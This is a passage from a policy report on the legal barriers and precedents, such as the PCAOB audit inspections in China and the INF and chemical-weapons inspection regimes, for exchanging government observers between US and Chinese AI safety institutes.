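| Unreleased weights that the October draft would restrict | Letter of intent, then export licence | Commerce authorities, with science officials | 30 working days, then 15 |
| Weights that the draft would prohibit | None available | Nobody can license it | None |

These approvals are separate from any that secrecy law requires, and passing on a state secret can be a crime even if the data rules allow the transfer.

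The observer's notebook will probably start out as ordinary data. One note about a delayed test is harmless, but six months of notes on how several models attack industrial systems could amount to important data. A ministry might notify the laboratory of this in the fourth month. An assessment of 57 working days takes more than eleven weeks, so the observer would go home before it finished.

The laboratory could avoid this by applying before the observer arrives. Since the 2024 changes, an approved assessment is valid for three years and covers future transfers that keep to the approved purpose, type and amount. The application could describe a category, such as weekly reports on safety evaluations, without specifying what each report will contain. The rules are written for organisations sending out their own data. Because the observer writes the notebook, the agreement would also have to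 make the laboratory responsible for applying.

An evaluation log may need approval from two agencies before it can leave China, and approval from one would not bind the other. If the log contains a Chinese model's correct instructions for a chemical weapon, the Cyberspace Administration of China could treat the log as important data, and the Commerce Ministry could treat the instructions as controlled technology.

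The ministry's 45-day limit excludes time for expert opinions and site visits, and it doesn't apply when a case is important enough to go to the State Council. An ordinary licence permits one export to one user, which suits a single file better than six months of logs. A general licence permits repeated exports for up to three years, but the applicant needs an established end user and a record of exporting similar items, and a safety laboratory may have neither.

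NIST would also have to promise not to pass the controlled material to any third party without the ministry's consent. That could stop NIST from showing the log to the NSA, whose experts might be best able to judge it.

The 2024 regulation offers a simpler route for certain low-risk exports, such as items going back to their owner after repair. The exporter only has to register each time. The Commerce Ministry can add to this group without going to the State Council, so it could include logs for official AI observers. Until it does, the observer could leave the worst logs in Shanghai and report only a score and a judgement, but Washington would then have to trust one person's reading of them.

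Under the draft, taking a copy of the weights to Washington would be an export. If the model were restricted, the laboratory would need a letter of intent from the authorities before beginning substantive negotiations on the transfer. The commerce authorities would then examine the signed contract before issuing the licence. Taipei Times (2020) described the same two steps when China added algorithms to the catalogue.

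China's draft would exempt access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program send questions to a model over the internet and receive answers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A NIST evaluator in Maryland could therefore test a closed Chinese model without an export licence, if its developer allowed it. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was stricter, because it required a licence for such access.

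### Chinese weights that anyone can download

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. CAISI can download such a model, run it on its own computers and publish the results without approval from the CAC or the Commerce Ministry, because the files are already public. It can also repeat a test that the Shanghai laboratory claims to have run, and the observer can then ask about any large difference in the scores.

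The October draft would exempt technology that is already public. But publishing a new model with more than 2 trillion parameters would send its weights abroad for the first time, so the developer might have to register, even if the licence were then granted automatically. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final. More models will soon exceed the 2-trillion threshold, since Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

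Published weights also leave out much of what an observer would be sent to check. Developers usually keep their training data and training code private, and the released weights don't show which earlier versions they tested or whether a training team reused the hacking exercises. Someone still has to read unpublished records in Shanghai to find that out, and China's data and export rules may prevent those records from leaving the country.

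## How American audit inspectors gained access to Chinese company records

China has already agreed once to let American inspectors read and take away unpublished records that its secrecy rules protected. The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. China obstructed them for more than a decade, then agreed to the inspections in August 2022, after Congress threatened to ban Chinese companies from those exchanges. It did not amend any statute to let them in. The inspectors were still working in Shanghai in October 2026.

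### Why China kept the inspectors out

An auditor's working papers record what it checked before it approved a company's accounts, such as bank confirmations, contracts and notes on doubtful sales. PCAOB inspectors read the papers from a sample of audits to see whether the auditor checked enough. An AI observer would do a similar job by checking how an AI safety institute examined a developer's model.

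American law required Chinese auditors of US-listed companies to show inspectors their working papers, but Chinese law stopped them. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and the secrecy and archives authorities issued rules that kept working papers in China and left on-site inspections mainly to Chinese regulators. The Securities Law, as revised in 2019, is stricter. Article 177 bars foreign securities regulators from collecting evidence directly in China and forbids anyone to send documents about securities business out of the country without consent from the CSRC and other responsible departments.

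The auditors could not satisfy both governments. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for refusing to hand over papers about clients the SEC suspected of fraud. An SEC judge ruled in 2014 that the four should be suspended for six months, and they settled the next year for $500,000 each. Staff at a Shanghai laboratory could face the same conflict if an agreement promised an observer files that Chinese law still forbade the staff to share.

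Negotiation achieved little during these years. The PCAOB signed a memorandum with China in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but soon concluded that it was not getting enough access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In December 2021 the PCAOB complained that China required a cooperative agreement before giving access, and that China then took positions that kept the two sides from completing or fully carrying one out.

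### The threat of a trading ban

In April 2020 Luckin, a Chinese coffee chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million in sales. The next month the Senate unanimously passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December.

Under the Act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign government is preventing it from "completely" inspecting auditors. If so, the SEC identifies the companies that use those auditors. The Act originally barred a company's shares from trading in the United States after the SEC had identified the company for three consecutive years. Congress shortened this to two years in December 2022.

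The PCAOB made its first determination against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It named 35 audit firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong, and the SEC then identified more than 170 companies that used them, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. The Congressional Research Service valued the roughly 200 Chinese companies traded in the United States at a total of $1.3 trillion.

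The threat was credible partly because American negotiators could not bargain it away. The SEC had to impose the ban once the PCAOB had made its determinations for enough years. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the Act had probably prompted China to reach an agreement, because American markets were still an important place for Chinese companies to raise money.

China also reduced the amount of information it would have to reveal. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would voluntarily delist from the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB could still request records of their past audits, but not of audits for years after they left. A government expecting an AI observer could likewise move its most sensitive work to another building before the visit.

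### The terms of the 2022 agreement

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. Two further agreements cover inspections and investigations, according to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*. The SEC has not published the text, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders have to rely on what each side said about it. The American account comes mainly from the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement, and the Congressional Research Service set it beside the Chinese one:

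| Term | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations | The two sides communicate thoroughly to plan inspections and investigations |
| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers with nothing blacked out | The two sides must agree on how to use and protect certain sensitive data |
| Interviews | The PCAOB can question everyone who worked on an audit | Chinese officials take part in the interviews |
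| Taking information away | The PCAOB keeps what it needs and can pass it to the SEC | Chinese officials obtain the material and hand it over, subject to China's data laws |

These accounts differ in emphasis but can both be true. The PCAOB chooses an audit, the Chinese auditor gives the papers to Chinese officials, and the officials give them to the PCAOB. Because every document passes through the Chinese regulator, the auditor has the consent that Article 177 requires. This step could also provide the approval that Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires before data go to a foreign law-enforcement body. But this arrangement also lets Chinese officials delay documents or leave some out.

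The agreement gives inspectors "view only" access to the most sensitive material, a limited set of restricted data such as personal information. They can read this data but don't routinely take copies. They can keep any of it that they need to support a finding. This matters because an inspector who accuses an auditor of missing a fraud has to be able to prove it later.

China also signed the agreement knowing that the SEC, which sues companies and their executives, could receive what the inspectors collected. An observer agreement would likewise need to specify whether NIST may pass reports to export-control investigators.

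### The first inspections

The PCAOB then tested whether the agreement worked in practice. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the results. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight audits.

Its staff deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. They told neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities what they had chosen until after the agreement was signed. They also added audits during the visit, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. An AI observer could do the same by asking early for the records of a hacking evaluation, which the host would least like to show, and by choosing further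 tests after arrival.

The inspectors read thousands of pages. To test whether documents could leave, they asked for one batch halfway through the inspections and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The PCAOB was also running separate investigations into possible misconduct. It gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August and finished taking their testimony on schedule on 11 November. The PCAOB reported that Chinese officials had not withheld or blacked out anything it requested.

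On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 determinations. This restarted the count towards a trading ban, as Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies* (2023) explained. The PCAOB can make a new determination at any time if China obstructs it again.

In inspection reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB identified serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it reviewed and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A serious deficiency means that the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB had said the previous December that the number and type of problems were similar to those in other first inspections around the world.

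The poor results are some of the best evidence that the access was real, because a host that controlled what the inspectors saw would probably have steered them towards better audits. But the PCAOB was judging an agreement it had negotiated, and a finding of obstruction would have hurt American shareholders as well as Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service had noted in September that the first batch of firms selected included none managed by China's central government. The PCAOB later said that its sample included large state-owned enterprises but did not name them, so outsiders can't tell how sensitive the papers were.

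### Which Chinese rules changed

China changed its written rules only after the first inspections had finished. On 24 February 2023 the CSRC, the Ministry of Finance, the secrecy administration and the archives administration issued revised confidentiality provisions for companies that list abroad. The provisions took effect on 31 March, according to Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023). The CSRC had published a draft in April 2022, according to Han Kun's *Overseas IPOs* (2022). It was therefore preparing the change months before it signed the agreement.

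The new provisions mainly removed the 2009 requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections or that foreign regulators rely on the results of Chinese inspections. Foreign regulators can inspect through a cross-border cooperation arrangement, with help from the CSRC or another responsible authority. A company or auditor must get consent from one of these authorities before cooperating with an inspection or providing documents for one.

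Much of the old protection remained. Working papers produced in mainland China must stay there unless the authorities approve their removal. A company that wants to give an auditor or foreign regulator a document containing state secrets or government work secrets must get approval from the responsible department and file a record with the secrecy administration. The provisions explicitly apply these duties to companies that list through a foreign holding company, as many Chinese technology firms do.

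China left the statutes behind these rules in place. Article 177 of the Securities Law still bars foreign regulators from investigating on their own, and the State Secrets Law and the Data Security Law still apply to the audit papers. Chinese officials complied with these laws by granting approvals and attending the inspections. This suggests that a joint document from the responsible ministries could remove much of the legal barrier to an AI observer without changing the statutes, provided the secrecy administration also signs it. The observer would still depend on officials, who could withhold later approvals.

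### Whether access has lasted

Access appears to have lasted for four years. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million because staff had cheated on training tests, and in March 2024 it penalised three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm. China therefore kept the agreement going after the PCAOB had penalised well-known firms.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the organisation. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), and met the CSRC's chairman and a vice finance minister in Beijing. The American side repeated that it would not lower its inspection standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued full access.

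China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the visit came as Washington was increasing its scrutiny of the agreement. Neither account mentions a new finding of obstruction. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because both regulators have good reason to present the arrangement as a success and most of what the inspectors see remains confidential.

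The commercial pressure behind the agreement may be weakening. The number of Chinese listings in New York hit a record low in the first half of 2026, although Chinese regulatory data showed a steady line of companies waiting to list there (Wu, *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street*, 2026). In July, Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to restrict market access for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, a request unrelated to audits (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar*, 2026). If Washington excludes Chinese companies even when China cooperates with the inspectors, Beijing has less to gain from letting them in.

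The agreement could also have failed because of a change in Washington. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but Senate rules kept the measure out of the final bill. China had signed the agreement with the PCAOB, so the SEC might have had to negotiate a new one. An observer agreement should therefore state that it binds any successor to the body that signs it.

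### How far the comparison holds for an AI observer

The most useful part to copy is the agreement between the agencies that oversee auditors. The CSRC had authority over the Chinese auditors and could take responsibility for them before other parts of the Chinese government. Its signature gave inspectors something close to the written assurance that German drug companies sought for their own inspectors. The CnAISDA network has no such authority over its members, so a ministry would have to sign on China's behalf.

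Hong Kong offered a partial compromise on location. It belongs to China but has its own legal system, and American inspectors could work there without entering the mainland. The legal problem remained, because China's data law also restricts transfers from the mainland to Hong Kong. By 2026 inspectors were working in Shanghai, so starting in Hong Kong may have helped both sides become comfortable with the arrangement. Two AI institutes could likewise begin by reviewing selected logs in a third country, such as Singapore, though each would need permission to take its logs there. An observer who stayed in Singapore would learn little about whether evaluators in Shanghai pass their hacking exercises to a nearby training team.

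View-only access would let observers in Shanghai read a sensitive log without copying it, which would avoid some of China's controls on data leaving the country. It would not help CAISI, in Maryland, show controlled technology to foreign observers, because the American deemed-export rule applies as soon as they see it.

The audit agreement is also no guide to how the United States might admit a Chinese official. China called the arrangement reciprocal, but American companies generally do not list shares in Shanghai, so Chinese inspectors had little to examine in the United States. Washington did not have to relax an export control, visa rule or clearance requirement. Chinese security officers might also see a NIST employee with a desk at the laboratory for six months as more of an intelligence risk than a PCAOB inspector, who works for what is legally a private non-profit corporation and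 comes for a limited review.

No AI safety institute depends on the other country the way Chinese companies depended on New York's investors. Congress could try to create similar pressure by making sales of advanced chips to China conditional on access for an observer. But members who think those sales are dangerous would not want to offer them as a reward, and China might set its own conditions in response. The two governments would more likely have to rely on reciprocity, with each treating its guest well to protect its own observer abroad. That gives neither much reason to admit an observer to begin with.

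Audit papers also differ from AI evaluation logs in the harm they could do if disclosed. Audit papers can reveal a government contract or the size of an oil field, and China had real reasons to protect some of them. But they rarely help anyone build a weapon, and many describe business that finished months earlier. An evaluation log might contain a working attack on a power grid, written by an unreleased model. Officials who approve the transfer of a bank confirmation may well refuse to transfer that log.

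## How arms-control inspectors were given legal access to American, Soviet and Chinese sites

The United States has already let inspectors from rival countries into its missile and chemical industries. One part of the EAR allows foreign chemical-weapons inspectors, including Chinese citizens, to see and hear controlled technology in American plants. The Chinese observer at CAISI couldn't use that permission as written, because it covers only one international organisation. BIS could write a similar permission for AI, but an AI observer would usually learn more that is useful to a rival than these inspectors did.

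### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range (State Department, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). It also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years, to check that banned missiles weren't coming out.

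In mid-1988, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the Hercules plant at Magna, which made the Pershing II missile. The Americans chose to watch the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, near the Urals, which made the Soviet SS-20. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) points out that foreigners could not normally go there.

Most of the inspectors' legal access came from the treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reproduces. Each government sent the other a list of up to 200 proposed resident inspectors, all of them its own citizens. The host had 20 days to reject anyone on the list, without having to give a reason. Within 30 days of receiving the list, it had to issue the others visas valid for at least two years, so a consular officer couldn't reconsider an inspector's entry before each trip.

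The inspectors had the same immunity from prosecution as diplomats, and the host could not search their papers, homes or offices. But if the host decided that an inspector had broken the rules, the inspector's own government had to remove that person from the country immediately.

The protocol also barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission, but it did not require the host's permission. Soviet inspectors in Utah could therefore report everything to Moscow without breaking a promise to the United States. An AI agreement could copy that rule.

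The inspectors' daily life was much more restricted. Escorts could accompany them everywhere. With permission, they could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, but only for leisure. The host country examined their equipment when it arrived and could impound anything unrelated to the inspection. It also had to provide at least two telephone lines to the inspectors' embassy.

The resident inspectors had no right to walk through the production halls. They could patrol the perimeter and check what left through the gates, in several steps:

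1. They weighed or measured vehicles leaving the plant. If a vehicle was too small or too light to carry a banned missile, they let it go.
2. If a larger vehicle supposedly held no missile, the host had to prove that any big container or covered object inside it was harmless.
3. If the host declared a missile, the inspectors could measure and weigh its canister and use equipment that produced an image of the contents.
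4. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside, but the missile stayed where it was.

The last two steps mattered at Votkinsk because the plant still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. One of the SS-25's stages looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. The Americans wanted to use an X-ray scanner to tell the missiles apart. Even this narrow check could come close to revealing a secret design, and the two sides argued over how the scanner should operate. In March 1990 several missiles left the plant without being scanned.

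Only the two superpowers were parties to the INF Treaty, but many of the missiles stood on their allies' territory. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that those allies therefore had to consent to some of the inspections. If a CAISI evaluation used secret test questions from the UK institute, Britain would probably want to be asked for its consent before a Chinese observer read them.

The resident inspections ended in 2001, although the ban on the missiles continued. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, citing Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). An AI agreement should let observers stay as long as the promises they are checking remain in force.

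### Chemical inspectors and private American companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, and visit factories that make or use certain chemicals. Many of the American factories belong to private companies, which the Constitution protects against unreasonable searches. This had been less of a problem at Magna, where Hercules made missiles for the government and presumably did not want to refuse inspections.

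Congress therefore passed an implementing act in October 1998. The act requires the government to ask a plant's owner for consent first. The owner can refuse for any reason or none, and if they do, the government must go to a judge.

For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows, among other things, that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers the site and that the OPCW chose it properly. The government doesn't have to suspect the company of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection, in which one country accuses another of cheating, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

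CAISI belongs to the government, so an observer there wouldn't need a warrant. A warrant would matter only if the agreement let the observer follow a test into a developer's offices.

The Convention also contains a role quite close to the AI observer's. A country that requests a challenge inspection may send a representative, who can be one of its own citizens, to watch it if the inspected country agrees. Governments have apparently never used the procedure, so nobody knows how well an inspected country would treat the representative.

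As a safeguard, Congress set rules on who accompanies the inspectors. An FBI agent goes with each team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join them, presumably so that companies needn't fear fines for violations unrelated to weapons. Excluding these regulators is a precedent for keeping BIS investigators away from the American observer's work in Shanghai.

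The President can object to an individual inspector who might endanger national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection. The President may also deny a request to inspect a facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The Convention gives governments no general right to refuse inspections. An American refusal could therefore be legal under U.S. law but violate the Convention, and other governments could cite it to justify refusing inspections of their own sites.

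The act also prohibits sending any sample that inspectors collect in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Inspectors have to test it on site or use an American laboratory, which makes it harder for a rival to study a company's product. But if they distrust the American result, they can't have the sample retested abroad.

### Protecting the companies' secrets

A facility agreement between the United States and the OPCW can settle many questions about access in advance. Under the U.S. Code, it must list the areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples that inspectors may examine, and those they may not. The inspected company can take part in preparing the agreement. CAISI could use the same method to get each developer's consent before an observer arrives, instead of asking about one document at a time.

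Under the U.S. Code, an inspection doesn't extend to research data, prices, personnel files or patent data unless the Convention requires it. Chemical inspectors can usually do without research data, but the same exclusion would leave an AI observer with very little to read, because test plans and evaluation logs are research data.

The act also gives officials legal authority to share companies' confidential information in chemical inspections, which solves a problem there that the Trade Secrets Act still poses for CAISI. The U.S. Code requires the government to give the OPCW and other member countries the information that the Convention entitles them to, and BIS repeats this requirement in its own rules. The information is exempt from public release. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison, and Congress extended the confidentiality section to the OPCW's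 staff.

Congress also provided for compensation if an inspection exposes a company's secrets. The company can sue the United States for the loss, and the government can't claim immunity. If the company makes a plausible case that an inspector took its information, the government has to disprove it. Under the U.S. Code, the court must consider, among other factors, whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

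The government can then try to recover the money, and can sue a foreign country that refuses to pay if one of that country's citizens caused the loss while acting as an inspector at its behest. The government must also impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose actions it was held liable for, and for at least five years on a country that knowingly helped with the leak. The President can waive the sanctions on a country.

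Similar promises might persuade an AI developer to let an observer read its logs, but they would be expensive to keep because one valuable training method could be worth far more than CAISI's annual budget. The source of a leak would also be hard to prove. AI companies often arrive at similar methods independently, so a new skill in a Chinese model six months after the observer's posting would be weak evidence that the observer had leaked anything.

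### How China admits chemical inspectors

China relied on administrative regulations, which the State Council issued in December 1995, before the Convention took effect. They require organisations that make, sell or use controlled chemicals to report to the chemical-industry authorities and accept their inspections. OPCW teams then visit as guests of the government, accompanied by Chinese officials.

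Chinese companies do not appear to have anything like the American owner's right to insist on a warrant. That makes access simpler for the inspectors but, as with the audit inspections, more dependent on the officials who arrange it.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology now runs the chemical system and houses the office that deals with the OPCW. If Beijing wanted to start with a ministry that already knew how to receive foreign inspectors, the ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a CnAISDA member, might be an easier first host than the Shanghai laboratory. The chemical rules would not help the American observer, since they cover only listed chemicals.

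China has also opened some civilian nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons. The sites include a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province. China offered them voluntarily, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and its military sites remain closed.

### Nuclear safeguards and managed access

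The American nuclear arrangement is also voluntary. In 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. Congress passed an implementing act in December 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. By comparison, Soviet inspectors reached Utah within about seven months of the INF Treaty's signing. Both leaders wanted quick results, and far fewer private companies were involved.

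Under the protocol's national-security exclusion, the United States will not allow inspection of, or declare information about, anything of "direct national security significance", and it alone decides what that covers. Congress explained in findings in the U.S. Code that the United States had joined mainly to show commitment and encourage other countries to accept such inspections.

The national security exclusion is fairly harmless in the nuclear case. Everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, so an inspector who sees only its civilian plants isn't missing a secret weapons programme. An AI observer, however, is supposed to find out whether declared safety work is hiding something else. If the host can close any room by calling it important to national security, the observer may be kept out of the rooms where the hidden work would be found.

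The implementing act adds further limits, listed in the U.S. Code:

- Sensitive sites of the Defense and Energy Departments stay closed, and inspectors receive no classified information.
- Citizens of countries on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism can't inspect. China isn't on that list.
- American officials accompany the inspectors at all times.
- The President must have the open sites checked for counter-intelligence risks at least every five years.
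- Inspectors can't take environmental samples, such as dust that might contain traces of uranium, unless the President first makes certain findings and reports them to Congress.

When access would expose something sensitive, the United States can use managed access, which lets inspectors do their work within agreed limits that protect secrets. The protocol allows this to protect commercial secrets as well as national security, and the act preserves the government's right to limit inspectors' access, according to the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

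The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the clearest examples of how a host can admit inspectors and still protect its secrets. The host can remove sensitive papers from offices and cover equipment. It can limit a chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present, so inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It can ask inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random, which protects most of the site but leaves the host unsure which rooms they will pick. In exceptional cases, it can let in one inspector instead of the whole team.

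Under managed access, the host can also log off its computers. This protects a chemical plant's business records while the inspector examines tanks and pipes, but it would end an inspection of an AI institute, where the evidence is on the computers. An AI institute would need different tools, such as software that hides the dangerous lines of a log but shows who opened the file and when.

Under the INF protocol, if a covered object was large enough to be a banned missile, the host had to show that it wasn't, for instance by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors weigh it. An AI agreement could similarly require an institute that withholds a log to offer the observer another way to check its grounds for refusing.

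### The export exception for inspectors

An inspector who has been allowed onto a site can still hear information that the EAR control. Licence Exception GOV deals with this for chemical weapons inspectors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (section 740.11) contains the exception, and five of its paragraphs each cover a different group.

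Paragraph (d), which covers the OPCW, permits the release of controlled technology relating to an inspection site. This includes what inspectors see of American equipment and what people tell them, in the United States or abroad. The paragraph also covers the use in other countries of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the U.S.", so BIS evidently accepted that inspectors would remember what they had learned. It refers to foreign nationals on the inspection team and does not exclude Chinese nationals.

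The permission covers only releases that serve the Convention's official inspections, and everyone must strictly protect confidential business information. It doesn't cover samples from American sites, and it covers certain military items only if they go to a group of close partners.

Paragraph (a), for nuclear inspectors, is narrower. It lets exporters send goods and software, such as equipment for monitoring a reactor, to the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. Both organizations must keep control of the items and return them when they are no longer needed. The paragraph doesn't mention technology, so it doesn't permit exporters to explain a controlled process to an inspector. Much nuclear technology falls under other agencies' rules anyway.

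The Chinese observer can't use either paragraph, because both are limited to the organisations they name and the observer works for a government. Paragraph (c) covers governments, but only "cooperating" ones, which include many American allies, Singapore and Taiwan, and exclude China. A British observer might be able to use paragraph (c) for some reports to London, though not for controlled cybersecurity items.

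Paragraph (b), which covers US agencies, might allow CAISI to show its own files under an agreement between the two governments. However, an ordinary executive agreement may not count as a programme "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". BIS has already resolved this question for NASA by stating in the paragraph that a Space Act Agreement, the kind of contract NASA makes with outside partners, meets the test. BIS could add an equivalent sentence about observers at NIST.

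Developers have a narrower route in the same paragraph. A company can release items in support of a US government agreement with a foreign government if it meets these conditions:

- The agreement is in force.
- The head of the responsible agency, or someone that person designates, has authorised the company in writing, specifying the items, the recipients and any restrictions.
- The company has a contract with a US agency to provide the items for the agreement.
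- The items aren't controlled for reasons of chemical or biological weapons.

CAISI's voluntary testing agreements might not count as such contracts. Even if they did, a developer's engineer could brief the observer on a controlled cyber log but not on a log that contained a controlled step for growing a pathogen.

So the exception as written gives CAISI a plausible argument and developers a partial one. A new paragraph modelled on (d) would be much safer. It could cover what the observer sees, hears and remembers at a named institute, as (d) does for a chemical plant. It would also have to cover the observer's reports to Beijing, which would be the hard part to get through the other departments. Paragraph (d) relies on the inspectors' organisation keeping what they learn confidential, whereas the AI observer's reports would go straight to a rival government.

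### The three regimes side by side

| | INF Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Treaty with an inspection protocol | Convention, with a 1998 act in the US and State Council rules in China | Additional Protocol, with a 2006 act |
| Who may be refused | Any proposed resident inspector | Inspectors to whom the President objects | Citizens of state sponsors of terrorism, and inspectors to whom the US objects |
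| What stays closed | The inside of the plant, for resident inspectors | Most research and business data; any US site the President closes | Anything of direct national security significance |
| Inspectors' immunity | Similar to a diplomat's | Similar to a diplomat's | For official acts |
| Treatment under Licence Exception GOV | No paragraph for the treaty | Covers technology that inspectors see or hear | Covers goods and software, but not technology |

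### Counting missiles and learning methods

INF inspectors measured canisters to learn whether they could hold a banned missile, and the measurements would not have helped Moscow or Washington build a better missile. An AI observer who reads how an evaluator got a model to break into a protected network may be able to repeat the method at home the following week. A government therefore has a good reason to refuse that observer even if it would accept an INF inspector.

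Chemical inspectors walk through working factories and talk to engineers, and some of what they hear is controlled technology. Congress and BIS wrote rules for that risk. The law can therefore allow an inspection in which the inspector learns something useful, provided the inspection is worth the risk.

However, a chemical inspector's main question is often simple, such as whether a listed chemical is present, and the host can hide almost everything else. An AI observer has to judge whether a test was serious, which requires seeing how the evaluators chose the tasks, what the model did and what the evaluators left out. OPCW inspectors also visit each plant briefly, whereas the AI observer would have six months to pick up the staff's working knowledge.

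Inspectors at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant only had to know what came out, so they didn't need to understand how the Soviets built a missile. An AI observer could likewise concentrate on what leaves the testing system. The institute would record every transfer of scores, exercises and model copies, and the observer would check whether any had gone to a training team. Most of these records would contain names, times and file sizes, from which a rival would learn very little about AI.

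This would work less well than it did at Votkinsk, because a missile needs a railcar and a large gate, while a set of hacking exercises fits on a memory stick and can be sent over any network connection. A member of staff could also remember the best exercises and describe them to a colleague on the training team. Transfer records wouldn't show whether the tests were any good, but they would give the observer something to check that neither government's export officials have much reason to withhold.

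## How an agreement on observers would become law in each country

The US President could probably sign an agreement admitting a Chinese observer to CAISI without going to Congress, provided existing law lets officials grant every permission the agreement requires. If a statute forbids something the observer needs, Congress has to change the statute. In China, a ministry could sign an agreement admitting an American observer, but an agreement that departs from a statute has to go to the legislature's Standing Committee. Neither government has publicly proposed such an agreement, and their talks on AI have produced much less so far.

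### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The Chinese and American governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed AI again in New York on 20 September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the New York talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first on AI under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultation. That mechanism is an awkward place to negotiate about observers, because trade officials cannot consent on behalf of the Ministry of State Security or the secrecy administration.

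President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue, whose next exchange was due by November (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

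Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He thought a channel for sharing warnings would need technical staff, who might work through the existing safety institutions. That would give CAISI and a Chinese counterpart a reason to speak regularly, but they could pass on warnings without anyone entering a foreign laboratory.

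Bessent described the planned exchange of testing practices in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The United States and China could exchange these practices by swapping documents that each had already cleared for release.

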